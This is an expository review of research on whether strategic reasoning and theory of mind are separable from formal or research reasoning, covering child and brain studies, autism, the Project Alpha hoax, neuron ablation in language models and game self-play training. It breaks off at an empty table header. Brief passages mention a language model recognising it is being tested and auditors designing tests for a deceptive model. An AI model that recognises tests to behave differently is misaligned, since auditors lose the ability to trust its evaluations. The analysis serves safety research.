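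In *Cognitive Skills, Strategic Sophistication, and Life Outcomes*, Fé, Gill and Prowse (2022) tested more than 700 children aged five to twelve at schools in Spain. They measured theory of mind directly and found only a low correlation between it and cognitive ability. In a competitive game, each ability predicted whether a child played at level 1, the best reply to how the children as a whole played. Older children were also more likely to play at level 2 when they knew their opponent had high cognitive ability.

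In a second game, children decided how to respond to another player's gift. The meaning of a small gift can depend on whether the giver could have given more. Theory of mind strongly predicted whether children took the giver's intentions into account, but cognitive ability had no influence.

This supports the separability view's claim that understanding minds is a distinct ability. A child who is good at puzzles may be poor at reading intentions. But the gift game did not require children to outwit anyone, and cognitive ability also helped in the competitive game. The results therefore do not show how well a very able reasoner with poor theory of mind would do against an opponent.

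Fé and colleagues also have some evidence that theory of mind and cognitive ability can develop independently. They compared children in parts of the Avon region of England where spending on primary schools had grown at different rates. Higher spending improved children's theory of mind, mainly among those from better-off families, but they found no evidence that it improved cognitive ability. Because this was a natural experiment, other differences between the areas may have contributed. The result also concerns understanding minds rather than strategic play.

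### Whether a strategic level belongs to the person

A level estimated from one game may not describe a lasting trait. In *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) had people play four "undercutting games", with payoffs set out in a table, and six two-player guessing games. They found no correlation between a person's levels in the two types of game. Knowing which of two people reasoned at a higher level in the undercutting games did not help predict which would do so in the guessing games.

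Players' levels were moderately stable across undercutting games but not across guessing games. Georganas and colleagues also gave players short quizzes on strategic and general intelligence, but the scores mostly failed to predict levels in either family of games. Gill and Prowse did find an advantage for high scorers, but only after players had learned from feedback, whereas Georganas and colleagues were interested in how people approach an unfamiliar game.

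Georganas and colleagues suggest that people have several ways of choosing a move, and that different games prompt different ones. Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford had earlier found more level-k reasoning in the same kind of guessing game, after giving players longer instructions and checking that they could work out the best reply to an opponent's move. A person's measured level may therefore depend more on the situation than on their ability.

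If skill at one strategic game does not predict skill at another, a low correlation between a strategic game and a research task would not show that strategy and research are separate abilities. Both could depend on a general ability that people apply in some settings and not in others.

Studies of chess players also give mixed results. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing either to stop the game and take the larger share of a growing pot, or to pass. A player who reasons backwards from the last turn will stop at once, because each player would do better to stop just before the other does. Chess players practise this kind of reasoning for years. According to Gill and Prowse, Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij found that 69% of chess players who moved first stopped immediately, including all the grandmasters. In a close replication by Steven Levitt, John List and Sally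 Sadoff, only 4% stopped immediately, and none of the grandmasters did.

A player who expects the opponent to pass can earn more by passing too, so passing is not necessarily a failure of reasoning. But the results conflict, so it is unsafe to assume that expertise in one strategic game will carry over to another. Georganas and colleagues also mention a study of beauty contest games that found no correlation between chess players' ratings and how likely they were to play strategically.

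### Two networks in the brain

Brain scans can show whether people use the same regions for formal reasoning and for thinking about other minds. The multiple-demand network, named by the neuroscientist John Duncan, includes regions on the outer surface of the frontal lobes and in the parietal lobes, towards the top and back of the head. It becomes active during many kinds of difficult task, including arithmetic, logic puzzles and holding items in memory. People with damage to it tend to do worse on tests of abstract reasoning.

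The theory-of-mind network includes the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, and the temporoparietal junction, above and behind each ear. In 2003, Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher found that the temporoparietal junction responded more to stories about a person with a false belief than to stories about an out-of-date photograph. In both kinds of story, the reader must track something that no longer matches the world, so the difference suggests that the region is involved in thinking about minds in particular. Researchers have since looked for a similar division inside language models.

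*Neural correlates of depth of strategic reasoning in medial prefrontal cortex* (Coricelli and Nagel, 2009) came close to comparing planning against nature with planning against an opponent. The study used functional MRI to measure changes in blood flow, a sign of brain activity, while people played the beauty contest for a prize of 10 euros per round. Each person played some rounds against nine other people and others against a computer that chose the nine other numbers at random, and the players knew this. The payoff rule was the same in both cases, but the computer's numbers did not depend on predictions of what anyone would do.

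Coricelli and Nagel, in *The neural basis of bounded rational behavior*, divide the 20 players into three groups. Seven played at about level 1 against the computer and at level 2 or higher against people. Ten stayed near level 1 against both, and three chose more or less at random. The group of seven shows that a low level need not mean low ability, because level 1 was the right way to play the computer and the same players reasoned at a higher level against people.

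The medial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction were more active when people played against other people. In the medial prefrontal cortex, the increase was larger in the seven players who reasoned at higher levels. The players also did calculations in the scanner, such as multiplying 66 by two-thirds, or by two-thirds twice. The calculations activated parts of the parietal lobes that were also active in both versions of the game, but they did not activate the medial prefrontal cortex.

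Coricelli and Nagel also scored each player's "strategic IQ" by how close their numbers came to the target. The score correlated with activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and in no other region of interest, and the score did not correlate with accuracy on the sums.

This is some of the better human evidence that strategic reasoning can be separated from research planning, because the game stayed the same while the kind of opponent changed. But multiplying by two-thirds is a poor proxy for planning research, so the lack of a correlation with arithmetic does not show that strategic skill is independent of the ability to choose good experiments. Twenty people is also a small sample for comparing individuals.

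The players who reasoned at higher levels also used regions with more general functions, including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobes. *Neural Mechanisms of Belief Inference during Cooperative Games* reports a similar split between regions in the stag hunt, a game in which two players can catch a stag together or something smaller alone. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex reflected how uncertain players were about their partner's strategy, while activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex reflected how many levels deep their reasoning went. Strategic play seems to combine a general ability to reason in steps with a more specialised ability to represent what someone else is thinking.

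### Human opponents and adaptive opponents

Studies that compare human opponents with computer ones can mix two differences, because a human opponent may also adapt to the player's moves. Believing that an opponent is human can by itself affect brain activity. In *Are women better mindreaders?*, people played the prisoner's dilemma, a game of cooperation and betrayal, thinking their opponent was a person in some rounds and a computer in others. The opponent's moves followed a preset random sequence in both cases, but the medial prefrontal cortex was more active when people thought they were playing a person.

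*Dissociable roles of left and right temporoparietal junction in strategic competitive interaction* describes a better way to separate the two differences. People competed against a human, a computer that learned from their choices and exploited them, and a computer that followed fixed probabilities. They played very similarly against the human and the learning computer. While they chose, activity patterns in the left temporoparietal junction were also more alike for these two opponents than for the human and the fixed computer. After they saw the result, the right temporoparietal junction was more active for the human than for either computer.

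Part of the theory-of-mind network therefore seems to respond to whether an opponent adapts, even if that opponent is a machine. This fits the distinction between planning against nature and planning against an opponent better than it fits a division between objects and people.

People also don't reason about other players' minds in every game. In *Neural mechanisms mediating degrees of strategic uncertainty*, Nagel, Heinemann and Coricelli (2018) asked whether players can assign probabilities to other people's choices as if they were playing against nature, which is close to what Kadane and Larkey recommended. In stag hunts, players behaved much as they did in lotteries, and the same brain regions were active in both. In entry games, where a player benefits from entering a market only if few others do, players also used regions that earlier studies had linked to high levels of strategic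 reasoning. The ability to handle risk may therefore be enough for some games against people but not for others.

A brain scan shows which regions are active during a task, but not whether a person needs those regions to do it well. Someone with a weak theory of mind might still reach the same decisions in another way. To find out, researchers have to study people who have difficulty with one ability but not the other.

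### A mathematician, a physicist and a computer scientist

Much of this research concerns autism, which psychologists have long associated with difficulty understanding other people's mental states. According to an article in The Psychologist, autistic children tend to be late in passing tests of whether they recognise someone else's false belief, and they tend to assume that everyone is telling the truth. *Theory of Mind and Self-Consciousness* (1999) treats autism and the speed with which young children acquire theory of mind as part of a strong case for a mechanism dedicated to that ability.

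In 1999, the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues described three very capable people with Asperger syndrome, which doctors now diagnose as autism. One was a mathematics professor who had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and the other two were university students of physics and computer science. The researchers showed them photographs of people's eyes and asked what each person was thinking or feeling. All three did poorly. They could easily tell from the same photographs whether each person was a man or a woman, so they had no trouble seeing the faces. They also did well on questions about physical mechanisms and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that requires planning several moves ahead.

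These cases show that a person can be outstanding in a science or in mathematics and still be poor at reading mental states from the eyes. They do not show how common this combination is, because the researchers studied only three people and chose them for being exceptional.

They also don't show that the three were poor strategists. Reading emotions from a face may help in poker or a sales meeting, but players in the beauty contest never see their opponents. Someone who fails to recognise regret in a photograph might still be able to predict a rival's next move from the rival's aims. To settle this, researchers need to give autistic people a strategic task.

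### Strategic play in autistic adults

Pantelis and Kennedy used the beauty contest to compare 30 autistic adults of average or above-average intelligence with 51 other adults of similar age and IQ and the same balance of men and women. Everyone played against the 250 students from the earlier contest, so the winning number was 24.

The autistic players chose an average of 30.2 and the others 31.8. In each group, about 43% picked a number below 28, which Pantelis and Kennedy took as a sign of reasoning at level 2 or above. This result was about six times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did. One person in each group chose exactly 24. Among the 221 students who had completed a questionnaire about autistic traits, the number of traits was almost uncorrelated with the number they chose (−0.009).

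The autistic group therefore had no obvious strategic deficit in this game, but the study could have missed a small one. With groups of this size and such varied answers, the averages would have to differ by about seven points to stand out clearly from chance, which is the gap between a level-2 answer of 22 and a level-3 answer of 15. The sample also does not represent autistic people with lower measured intelligence. In the full comparison group, before Pantelis and Kennedy removed some people to match it to the autistic group, those with higher IQs chose lower numbers, as Gill and Prowse's results would predict.

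Other tasks give different results. *Cooperation and heterogeneity of the autistic mind* found that some autistic adults playing a stag hunt had selective difficulty representing how sophisticated other players' strategies were. Players in that game had to revise their estimate of a particular partner over time, whereas the beauty contest required one guess about a large group. In *Strategic Deception in Adults with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, van Tiel, Deliens and colleagues used a computer game and found that autistic adults were as likely to deceive as other adults. It would therefore be wrong to treat autistic people as an example of researchers who cannot strategise.

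The beauty-contest result has at least two possible explanations. Autistic adults may have the theory of mind that the game requires, but struggle in everyday life to apply it quickly while attending to faces and conversation. Or some of them may reach the same answers in a different way, such as by explicit step-by-step reasoning. Pantelis and Kennedy say that the two groups could have used subtly different abilities, and suggest combining the game with brain scans to find out.

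The second explanation would matter for safety. Autistic adults often pass standard false-belief tests that they found hard as children. If they pass by reasoning their way to answers that other people reach intuitively, then a capable general reasoner can make up for a weakness in modelling minds. That would be evidence against a lasting separation between strategic reasoning and research planning, even if the brain has a specialised theory-of-mind network. But these studies do not show that autistic adults learned to pass this way.

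### Project Alpha

Wiener thought that scientists were easy to fool because they were used to an honest opponent. The magician James Randi tested one laboratory with a hoax he named Project Alpha. The physicist Peter Phillips had started the laboratory at Washington University in St Louis in 1979 to do psychical research. Randi arranged for two young conjurors, Steve Shaw and Michael Edwards, to volunteer there as psychics. They used simple tricks to appear to bend metal with their minds. For example, they swapped the labels on spoons, so that when the researchers measured a spoon again, its shape seemed to have changed.

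Randi had sent Phillips a list of precautions against trickery and offered to help. The laboratory did not follow most of this advice at first. When it tightened its controls, the effects largely disappeared, and in 1983 Randi revealed the hoax.

The researchers could measure the spoons accurately and still be misled, because they explained the results without considering that someone involved wanted a particular result. Their training in physical science had not been enough to make them look for that person's influence. An auditor who doesn't know that a language model can recognise a test makes the same kind of mistake.

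But this is weak evidence that scientists are poor at strategic reasoning. There was no comparison group, and lawyers or bankers might have done no better. People who set up a laboratory for psychical research may be unusually willing to believe in psychic powers. The conjurors also had far more practice at deceiving people than the researchers had at catching deceivers. The researchers may have been able to think of the tricks but not inclined to suspect their volunteers.

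The conjurors outwitted scientists without being scientists themselves, which a double dissociation or unequal practice could explain equally well. Someone designing a research assistant may learn more from what happened after the controls improved. The laboratory could protect itself with a list of precautions from an expert in deception, such as marking the spoons so that nobody could swap them, without its staff having to become skilled deceivers. Such a list works against known tricks, but a conjuror who has read it can look for a trick it does not cover.

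## Which parts of a language model do social and formal reasoning

Brain scans suggest that people use partly different regions for formal reasoning and for thinking about other minds. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division in six language models. The researchers identified the neurons that matter most for each of 46 tasks, then interfered with those neurons to see which other tasks the models got worse at. If strategic reasoning and research planning also depended on different neurons, engineers might be able to remove one ability and keep the other.

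The models came from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families and had between 24 billion and 123 billion parameters. Eight of the tasks tested grammar and word meaning. Twenty tested formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and reading computer code). Nine tested physical reasoning, such as whether an object will float, and nine tested social reasoning. Han and colleagues chose these four domains because each has its own network in the human brain, though they note that nobody has scanned people's brains during many of these tasks.

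### Attribution patching

Each task consists of minimal pairs, two versions of a question that differ in one detail and have different answers. In one social pair, Ali has either just won a competition and feels joyful or just lost it and feels sad. In an arithmetic pair, 132 − 129 becomes 130 − 129. Because the two versions are otherwise nearly identical, a difference in the model's internal activity probably reflects the detail that changes the answer. Han and colleagues used only pairs where a model got both versions right, and only tasks where it did so at least 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

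A neuron in these models is a unit that produces a single number, called its activation. Each model has between 1.3 and 2.5 million of the neurons that Han and colleagues studied. Swapping their activations one at a time would take millions of runs for every pair, so the researchers used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every swap at once:

1. Run the model on both versions and record each neuron's activation just before the answer.
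2. Measure L, the model's preference for the original version's correct answer over the alternative version's.
3. Calculate the gradient for each neuron, which is how fast L changes when that neuron's activation changes slightly.
4. Multiply the difference between the two activations by the gradient.
5. Add up the results over all the pairs in a task, and keep the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores.

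For neuron *i*, with activation *z*, the score on one pair is:

attributionᵢ = (zᵢ(original) − zᵢ(alternative)) × ∂L/∂zᵢ

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 when Ali wins and 0.5 when Ali loses, and its gradient is 0.4. Its score is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Another neuron's activation goes from 3.0 to 0, but its gradient is 0.01, so it scores only 0.03. The second neuron's activation changes more when the word changes, but the answer hardly depends on that neuron.

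The formula assumes that the effect of a swap is proportional to its size, which is only approximately true in a real network. The method also examines the model just before it answers, so some of the neurons it finds may help choose between "joyful" and "sad" without helping work out how Ali feels.

### How many neurons the tasks share

Han and colleagues measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of top neurons they share, divided by the number that belong to either. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains, and it was higher within domains in all six models. A program that grouped the tasks by overlap alone came close to recovering the four domains, scoring 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score expected by chance.

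If two tasks have 2,000 top neurons each, an overlap of 12.9% means they share about 460, and an overlap of 3.0% means about 120. Even tasks in the same domain have mostly different top neurons, so using different neurons doesn't by itself mean that two tasks rely on separate abilities. Tasks in different domains also share far more neurons than they would by chance, since two random sets of 2,000 drawn from 2 million would have only about two in common.

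The division is also less sharp when less important neurons are included. The overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap between them for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5%. Larger sets overlap more in any case, but Han and colleagues think they also include less specialised neurons that many tasks use. Someone who holds the general-faculty view could see these neurons as part of a common reasoning ability, but the neurons might instead do something more routine, such as helping the model answer in the required format.

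### Interfering with the neurons

To test whether the neurons affect the answers, Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% for one task and, while the model did another task, replaced their activations with those they would have had on the alternative version of the question. This is a form of ablation, which means disabling or replacing chosen parts of a network. For example, while the model read that Ali had won, they could set the top neurons for a task about desires to their values for when Ali had lost.

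Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. Formal tasks make up about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs, however, so the first figure mostly describes them. The results vary a good deal by domain:

| Domain | Loss on its tasks from its own neurons | Loss on other domains' tasks from its neurons | Loss on its tasks from other domains' neurons |
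|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, which matters most here. Interfering with social neurons lowered performance by 7.9 points on other social tasks and by 2.0 points on tasks in other domains. Assigning tasks to domains at random would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. Interfering with neurons from other domains lowered performance on social tasks by 3.7 points, and a gap as large as that between 7.9 and 3.7 would appear by chance about 15% of the time. Neither result meets the usual 5% standard, but with only nine social tasks, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

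A loss of 7.9 points also leaves most of the models' social ability intact. Swapping in misleading activations is harsher than removing neurons, because it pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Han and colleagues also set the neurons to zero in one of the Qwen models, which is closer to what an engineer would do to remove an ability. This reduced scores by only 1.5 points on social tasks, compared with 0.6 points on other tasks.

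An engineer could interfere with more neurons, but this would do more damage in other domains. In the same Qwen model, swapping activations in the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1% raised the average loss within a domain from 18.3 to 43.0 points and the loss in other domains from 2.0 to 16.6 points. An assistant that lost much of its social ability this way would probably also be a worse researcher.

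### Whether the division reflects reasoning

Tasks in the same domain often use similar words. Social questions mention people and feelings, while physical ones mention objects and materials. The neurons might therefore reflect the subject of a question rather than the reasoning needed to answer it.

Han and colleagues checked this by repeating the overlap analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 got both versions of a language pair right 77% of the time, but only 9% on social tasks, 5% on physical ones and 3% on formal ones. The last three scores are below chance because it tended to give the same answer to both versions. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. Since GPT-2 was given the same questions, their wording alone doesn't produce the division.

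But GPT-2 may represent the meaning of the questions less well than the larger models do, so this check doesn't completely rule out an effect of subject matter. The researchers also grouped the tasks by how similar their wording was. The best of four similarity measures scored 0.39 for recovering the domains, half the score for neuron overlap. Belonging to the same domain still predicted greater neuron overlap after the researchers allowed for similarity of wording, although the effect was much smaller with a measure that compares whole sentences than with cruder ones. Subject matter may explain part of the division, but probably not all of it.

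The models' training may explain the rest. Han and colleagues suggest that a network that uses the same neurons for different calculations can mix them up, and that learning one can overwrite another. Separate neurons reduce both problems. Specialisation might also save energy in the brain, but training doesn't reward a language model for using fewer neurons on a question. If this explanation is right, a model trained on ordinary text will tend to use separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning without anyone designing it to.

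### What the tasks leave out

None of the nine social tasks involves an opponent, so a person could do all of them perfectly and still be bad at poker. Three ask how someone feels, two ask whether behaviour is moral or appropriate, and two ask about relationships, such as whether Ali is Wei's boss. One asks what a person wants, given that they go to the gym every day. The remaining task is about belief. Ali is in a bakery and sees a candle there, and the model has to say whether Ali believes or doubts that the candle is in the bakery. Nobody is trying to mislead Ali, and nobody changes their behaviour because of the model's answer.

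The formal tasks are just as unlike research planning. A sum or a logic puzzle comes with all the information needed to solve it, whereas a researcher has to decide what to find out next. The study therefore compares abilities that strategists and researchers use, but it does not test whether a model uses different neurons for strategy and research.

If the division extends to harder tasks, a bluff might depend on both social and formal neurons, while an enzyme campaign might depend mostly on formal and physical ones. Disabling the social neurons would then impair bluffing more than research. But some strategic problems, such as the auditor's choice between two tests once someone has written down the payoffs, may not need the social neurons at all.

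The beauty contest could test this more directly. In one version of a minimal pair, a computer picks the other players' numbers at random and the best answer is about 33, while in the other version level-1 players pick them and the best answer is 22. The neurons with the highest scores would be those that matter when the other players are reasoning too. Researchers could interfere with these neurons and see whether the model got worse at choosing experiments.

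The six models also date from 2024 and early 2025, before today's strongest reasoning systems. Han and colleagues had them give short answers immediately, whereas a reasoning system can write out many steps first. If a reasoning system lost the neurons it uses to infer quickly what someone believes, it might still reach the answer by explicit logic, as some autistic adults may do on false-belief tests.

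Real problems also tend to need several kinds of reasoning together. Han and colleagues give the example of predicting the end of a detective novel, where a model may have to rule out suspects by logic, work out their motives, and judge whether a bullet could have come through a window. In alignment research, designing a test for a deceptive model similarly combines several kinds of reasoning. Even if different neurons handled each kind, removing the neurons for one could spoil the result.

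### An earlier search with mixed results

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, had less success in finding specialised social and reasoning neurons. They used localizers, tests that neuroscientists use to find a network in the brain by comparing its activity on two closely matched tasks. To find social neurons, they compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs, as Saxe and Kanwisher had done. To find reasoning neurons, they compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic.

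They then disabled the 1% of neurons that responded most selectively and compared the damage with that from disabling random neurons. Disabling the social neurons did more damage on questions about beliefs in four of ten models, and disabling the reasoning neurons did more damage on mathematics problems in three. The two kinds of neurons did not always occur together, since Phi-3.5-Mini had specialised reasoning neurons but no clear social ones.

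This doesn't necessarily contradict the later study. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested models with at most 13 billion parameters, and their social localizer had only ten stories of each kind. A localizer finds neurons that respond differently to two kinds of text, even if the answer doesn't depend on them, whereas attribution patching scores a neuron highly only if it also influences the answer.

The two studies differ sharply on how much other tasks depend on language neurons. AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialised language neurons in every model, and disabling them left a model unable to do any task put to it in words, because it could no longer understand the question. In Han and colleagues' study, interfering with language neurons lowered scores on other tasks by less than half a point. But Han and colleagues interfered with a smaller share of the neurons, and chose neurons that affected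 details such as whether a verb should be singular. Whether an ability looks separable can therefore depend on how researchers choose the neurons.

### Building the division in

A developer can build separate social and logical modules into a language model instead of waiting for training to produce them. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026) divided each layer of a pretrained language model into four modules, called experts, one each for language, logic, social reasoning, and following events over time. A component called a router chooses which expert handles each token.

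The researchers first train the experts on a small set of examples chosen to give each expert its speciality. They then freeze the experts and train the router on the same examples. Finally, they train the whole model on a much larger set of instructions. The finished models mostly sent social questions to the social expert and arithmetic to the logic expert. They did at least as well on reasoning tests as comparable models without the specialised experts.

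*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* reports that, in versions of its model with about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, removing the logic expert caused large losses on two sets of mathematics problems, while removing the social expert slightly improved the scores on both. This is encouraging for the view that strategic reasoning can be separated from research planning, since an engineer could delete a module meant for understanding people without harming the model's mathematics. The results were less clear on two broader collections of questions, where some groups of questions depended on one expert and others drew on several.

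Despite these results, a model without its social expert might still be able to understand people. All four experts came from a model that had already learned from human writing, and the last stage of training adjusted them together, so the others may have kept or acquired some social knowledge. In an earlier version of the work, AlKhamissi and colleagues ran the false-belief localizer on their models, and it did not pick out neurons in the social expert. They thought the localizer probably had too few stories, but the models may instead have been tracking beliefs outside the social expert. A safety engineer would need to rule this out before relying on the removal of that expert.

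### Theory of mind in ordinary conversation

Removing a model's ability to understand minds might also make it worse at following instructions, because people often mean more than they say. Linguists call working out this unstated meaning pragmatic reasoning. For example, a chemist who remarks that the last batch "looked a bit odd" probably wants the assistant to check the data before planning another round.

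In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models use the same mechanisms for pragmatic reasoning and theory of mind. They first compared the scores of 48 models on 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets of pragmatic ones. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.68. When the researchers controlled for model size and type of training, theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatic scores better than two tests of general language ability did.

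Language tests don't fully measure general capability, so it could still explain the correlation. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore also used localizers to look inside the models, with much larger sets of stories than AlKhamissi and colleagues had used. They did find neurons that affected performance on theory-of-mind tasks, and they describe their results as suggestive evidence that the two abilities share mechanisms.

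Some of their stories were about economic games, including the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. The proposer has to predict how the other player will respond, so these stories are closer to strategic reasoning than any of Han and colleagues' social tasks. But the researchers used the stories to locate neurons, not to measure how well a model would play.

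If an assistant uses some of the same neurons to understand instructions and to predict a rival, disabling those neurons would make it worse at both. Arbital's behaviorist genie would have a similar problem, because the ban on modelling minds would make it harder for the genie to interpret its instructions. Poorer understanding of instructions would matter less for tasks with a measurable goal, such as raising an enzyme's yield.

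## Whether training on games improves mathematics and science

Even if a language model uses partly different neurons for social and formal tasks, as Han and colleagues found, the same training could improve both. Researchers have tested this by having models practise games against an opponent and then giving them problems in mathematics and science. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on three games, with no mathematics problems, and its average score on eight tests rose from 34.0 to 44.5. Comparisons with other kinds of training suggest that most of this kind of gain doesn't depend on having an opponent.

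### Learning by self-play

In self-play reinforcement learning, a model plays both sides of a game and learns from the result. Liu and colleagues' method repeats these steps:

1. The model plays a game against itself. On each turn it writes out some reasoning and then a move.
2. When the game ends, the winning side scores 1 and the losing side −1, or both score 0 for a draw.
3. The training program subtracts the average score for that role in that game. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.3, a win for the first player counts as 0.7 and a loss as −1.3.
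4. The program adjusts the model's weights so that it becomes more likely to write text like that of the side with a positive result, reasoning included, and less likely to write text like that of the side with a negative one.
5. The updated model plays both sides of the next game.

Nobody marks the reasoning, and the opponent improves exactly as fast as the player.

The three games were tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game in which players trade resources that they value differently, and Kuhn poker. Kuhn poker uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player pays one chip and receives one card, and the third card stays hidden. A player can pass or bet a second chip. If one player bets, the other must match the bet or fold and lose one chip. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

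A player who holds the jack and faces a bet should always fold, because calling always loses two chips. With the queen, the right choice depends on the opponent. Let p be the probability that an opponent who bets has the jack. Calling wins two chips with probability p and loses two otherwise, so it averages 4p − 2. Folding always loses one, so calling is better when p is above 1/4. If the opponent always bets with a king, and bets with a jack a fraction b of the time, then p = b/(1 + b). The player should therefore call if the opponent bets with a jack more than a third of the time.

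A researcher might use mostly the same kind of arithmetic to decide whether a pilot study is worth its cost. The strategic part is estimating b, which depends on the opponent's aims and habits. A model that improves at Kuhn poker may have become better at the arithmetic, at estimating b, or at both, but only the arithmetic is obviously useful in mathematics.

### Gains on the tests

Six of the eight tests were in mathematics. The other two were GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. Liu and colleagues trained several models on all three games and report these averages:

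| Model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 49.6 | 10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 33.8 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 74.1 | 75.9 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 61.8 | 1.4 |

The first three are base models, not yet trained to follow instructions. The last three had already learned to follow instructions or to reason step by step, and they gained much less. High starting scores might explain this for two of them, but the Llama model started at 23.9 and had plenty of room to improve.

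The base models may have improved partly by learning to finish a task with a clear, valid answer, which helps on any test. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of tic-tac-toe games and 21.5% of Kuhn poker games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A player that picked moves at random won 24.5% and 31.3%. The model's games against itself lasted 1.7 moves on average early in training and 9.6 by the end. Tic-tac-toe takes at least five moves to win, so many early games probably ended with an illegal or unreadable move. Liu and colleagues gave the base model worked examples on at least two of the tests, which should have reduced unclear or invalid answers but may not have eliminated them.

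### What carried over from the games

Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to look for patterns of reasoning in 290 poker games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. They argue that three patterns carried over from poker to mathematics. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Expected-value calculation appeared in 78% of the games and 28% of the solutions, and pattern recognition in 35% of the games and 45% of the solutions.

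These figures measure how often each pattern appears in the two settings, not whether the model learned it from poker. The model had probably read many examples of mathematicians splitting problems into cases, and may have learned to do so from them. The label "pattern recognition" covers very different things. In one poker game, the model noticed that its opponent had won twice with a king and tried to work out how that player bet. In the matching mathematics example, it noticed that three consecutive whole numbers always add up to a multiple of three, which doesn't involve modelling an opponent.

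Getting better at a game was also not enough to raise the test scores. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Kuhn poker against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, instead of against itself. Its win rate against that opponent rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its test average was 33.4, slightly below its starting score. Training against a fixed Mistral model lowered the average to 29.6, whereas self-play on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4.

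A fixed opponent resembles nature in the sense used so far, because it doesn't change its strategy as the player learns. The gains may therefore require an opponent that adapts, but they could also come from self-play keeping the games at the right difficulty. The model won between 50% and 53% of its games against a recent version of itself, so it always had both successes and failures to learn from. Against Gemini, it won no games at first and later could exploit the same weaknesses repeatedly. A good series of mathematics problems can also keep the difficulty right, without an opponent.

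Skill did not always carry over from one game to another either. Training a version of the model only on tic-tac-toe raised its test average from 34.0 to 41.3, but its win rate at Kuhn poker rose only from 21.5% to 24.4%, still below random play. If tic-tac-toe had strengthened a general ability to outwit opponents, the model's poker play should have improved more. Georganas and colleagues similarly found that people's level in one type of game did not predict their level in another.

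Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, tried to reward only the reasoning that would be useful outside games. They used the same three games and had GPT-4 grade the reasoning in a sample of them. Training then replaced each game's result A with:

A × φ + 0.2 × ψ

Here φ measures how abstract the reasoning is, from 0 to 1, and ψ measures whether it deepens and adapts as the game goes on, from −1 to 1. A win worth 0.7 counts as 0.9 if φ and ψ are both 1, but as only 0.2 if φ is 0 and ψ is 1.

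The example of reasoning that deserves a φ near 0 is a player who folds a low card because a bet usually indicates strength. In the example for a φ near 1, the player lists the cases and computes expected values. The first player uses a simple model of the opponent, while the second does arithmetic. The method therefore discounts some of the reasoning that makes poker strategic, although a quarter of ψ rewards adapting to the opponent or the state of the game.

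Training with this method led to higher scores than plain self-play on mathematics, general reasoning and coding tests. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the score was 76%, about 5 points higher. This fits the idea that the benefit of game training has little to do with opponents. But the model also learns from GPT-4's grades, so the gains may not come from the games alone, and some of the tests are small. On AIME24, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, a rise from 10% to 20% means solving six problems instead of three.

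Feng and colleagues also reran the original self-play method with its published code. The trained model scored 45% on AMC-23, another set of competition problems, below the untrained model's 50%. Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6% on the same test, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. They also repeated their main experiment with three random seeds and got a stable average of 44.5. The overall gain is therefore probably real, but results on a single small test are unreliable.

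### The same teacher without games

In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly compared training on games with other kinds of training. They had GPT-5 invent 26 two-player games, and checked each one by having a different model program it independently from the same rules. In one game, each player's cards are added up and the sum is divided by a fixed number, and the player with the larger remainder wins. In another, a player who completes a square loses. The 26 new games and the three original ones gave 336 variants in total.

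The comparison used distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The larger model, Qwen3-32B, played both sides of each game, and the small model trained on its written reasoning and moves. Other copies of the small model trained on the same teacher's play of the three original games, or on its correct solutions to non-game problems in logic, spatial reasoning and competition mathematics. All the sets had the same budget of text. Li and colleagues then gave every model 13 tests:

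| Model | Before | Non-game problems | Original games | New and original games | Non-game gain as a share of the gain from new and original games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
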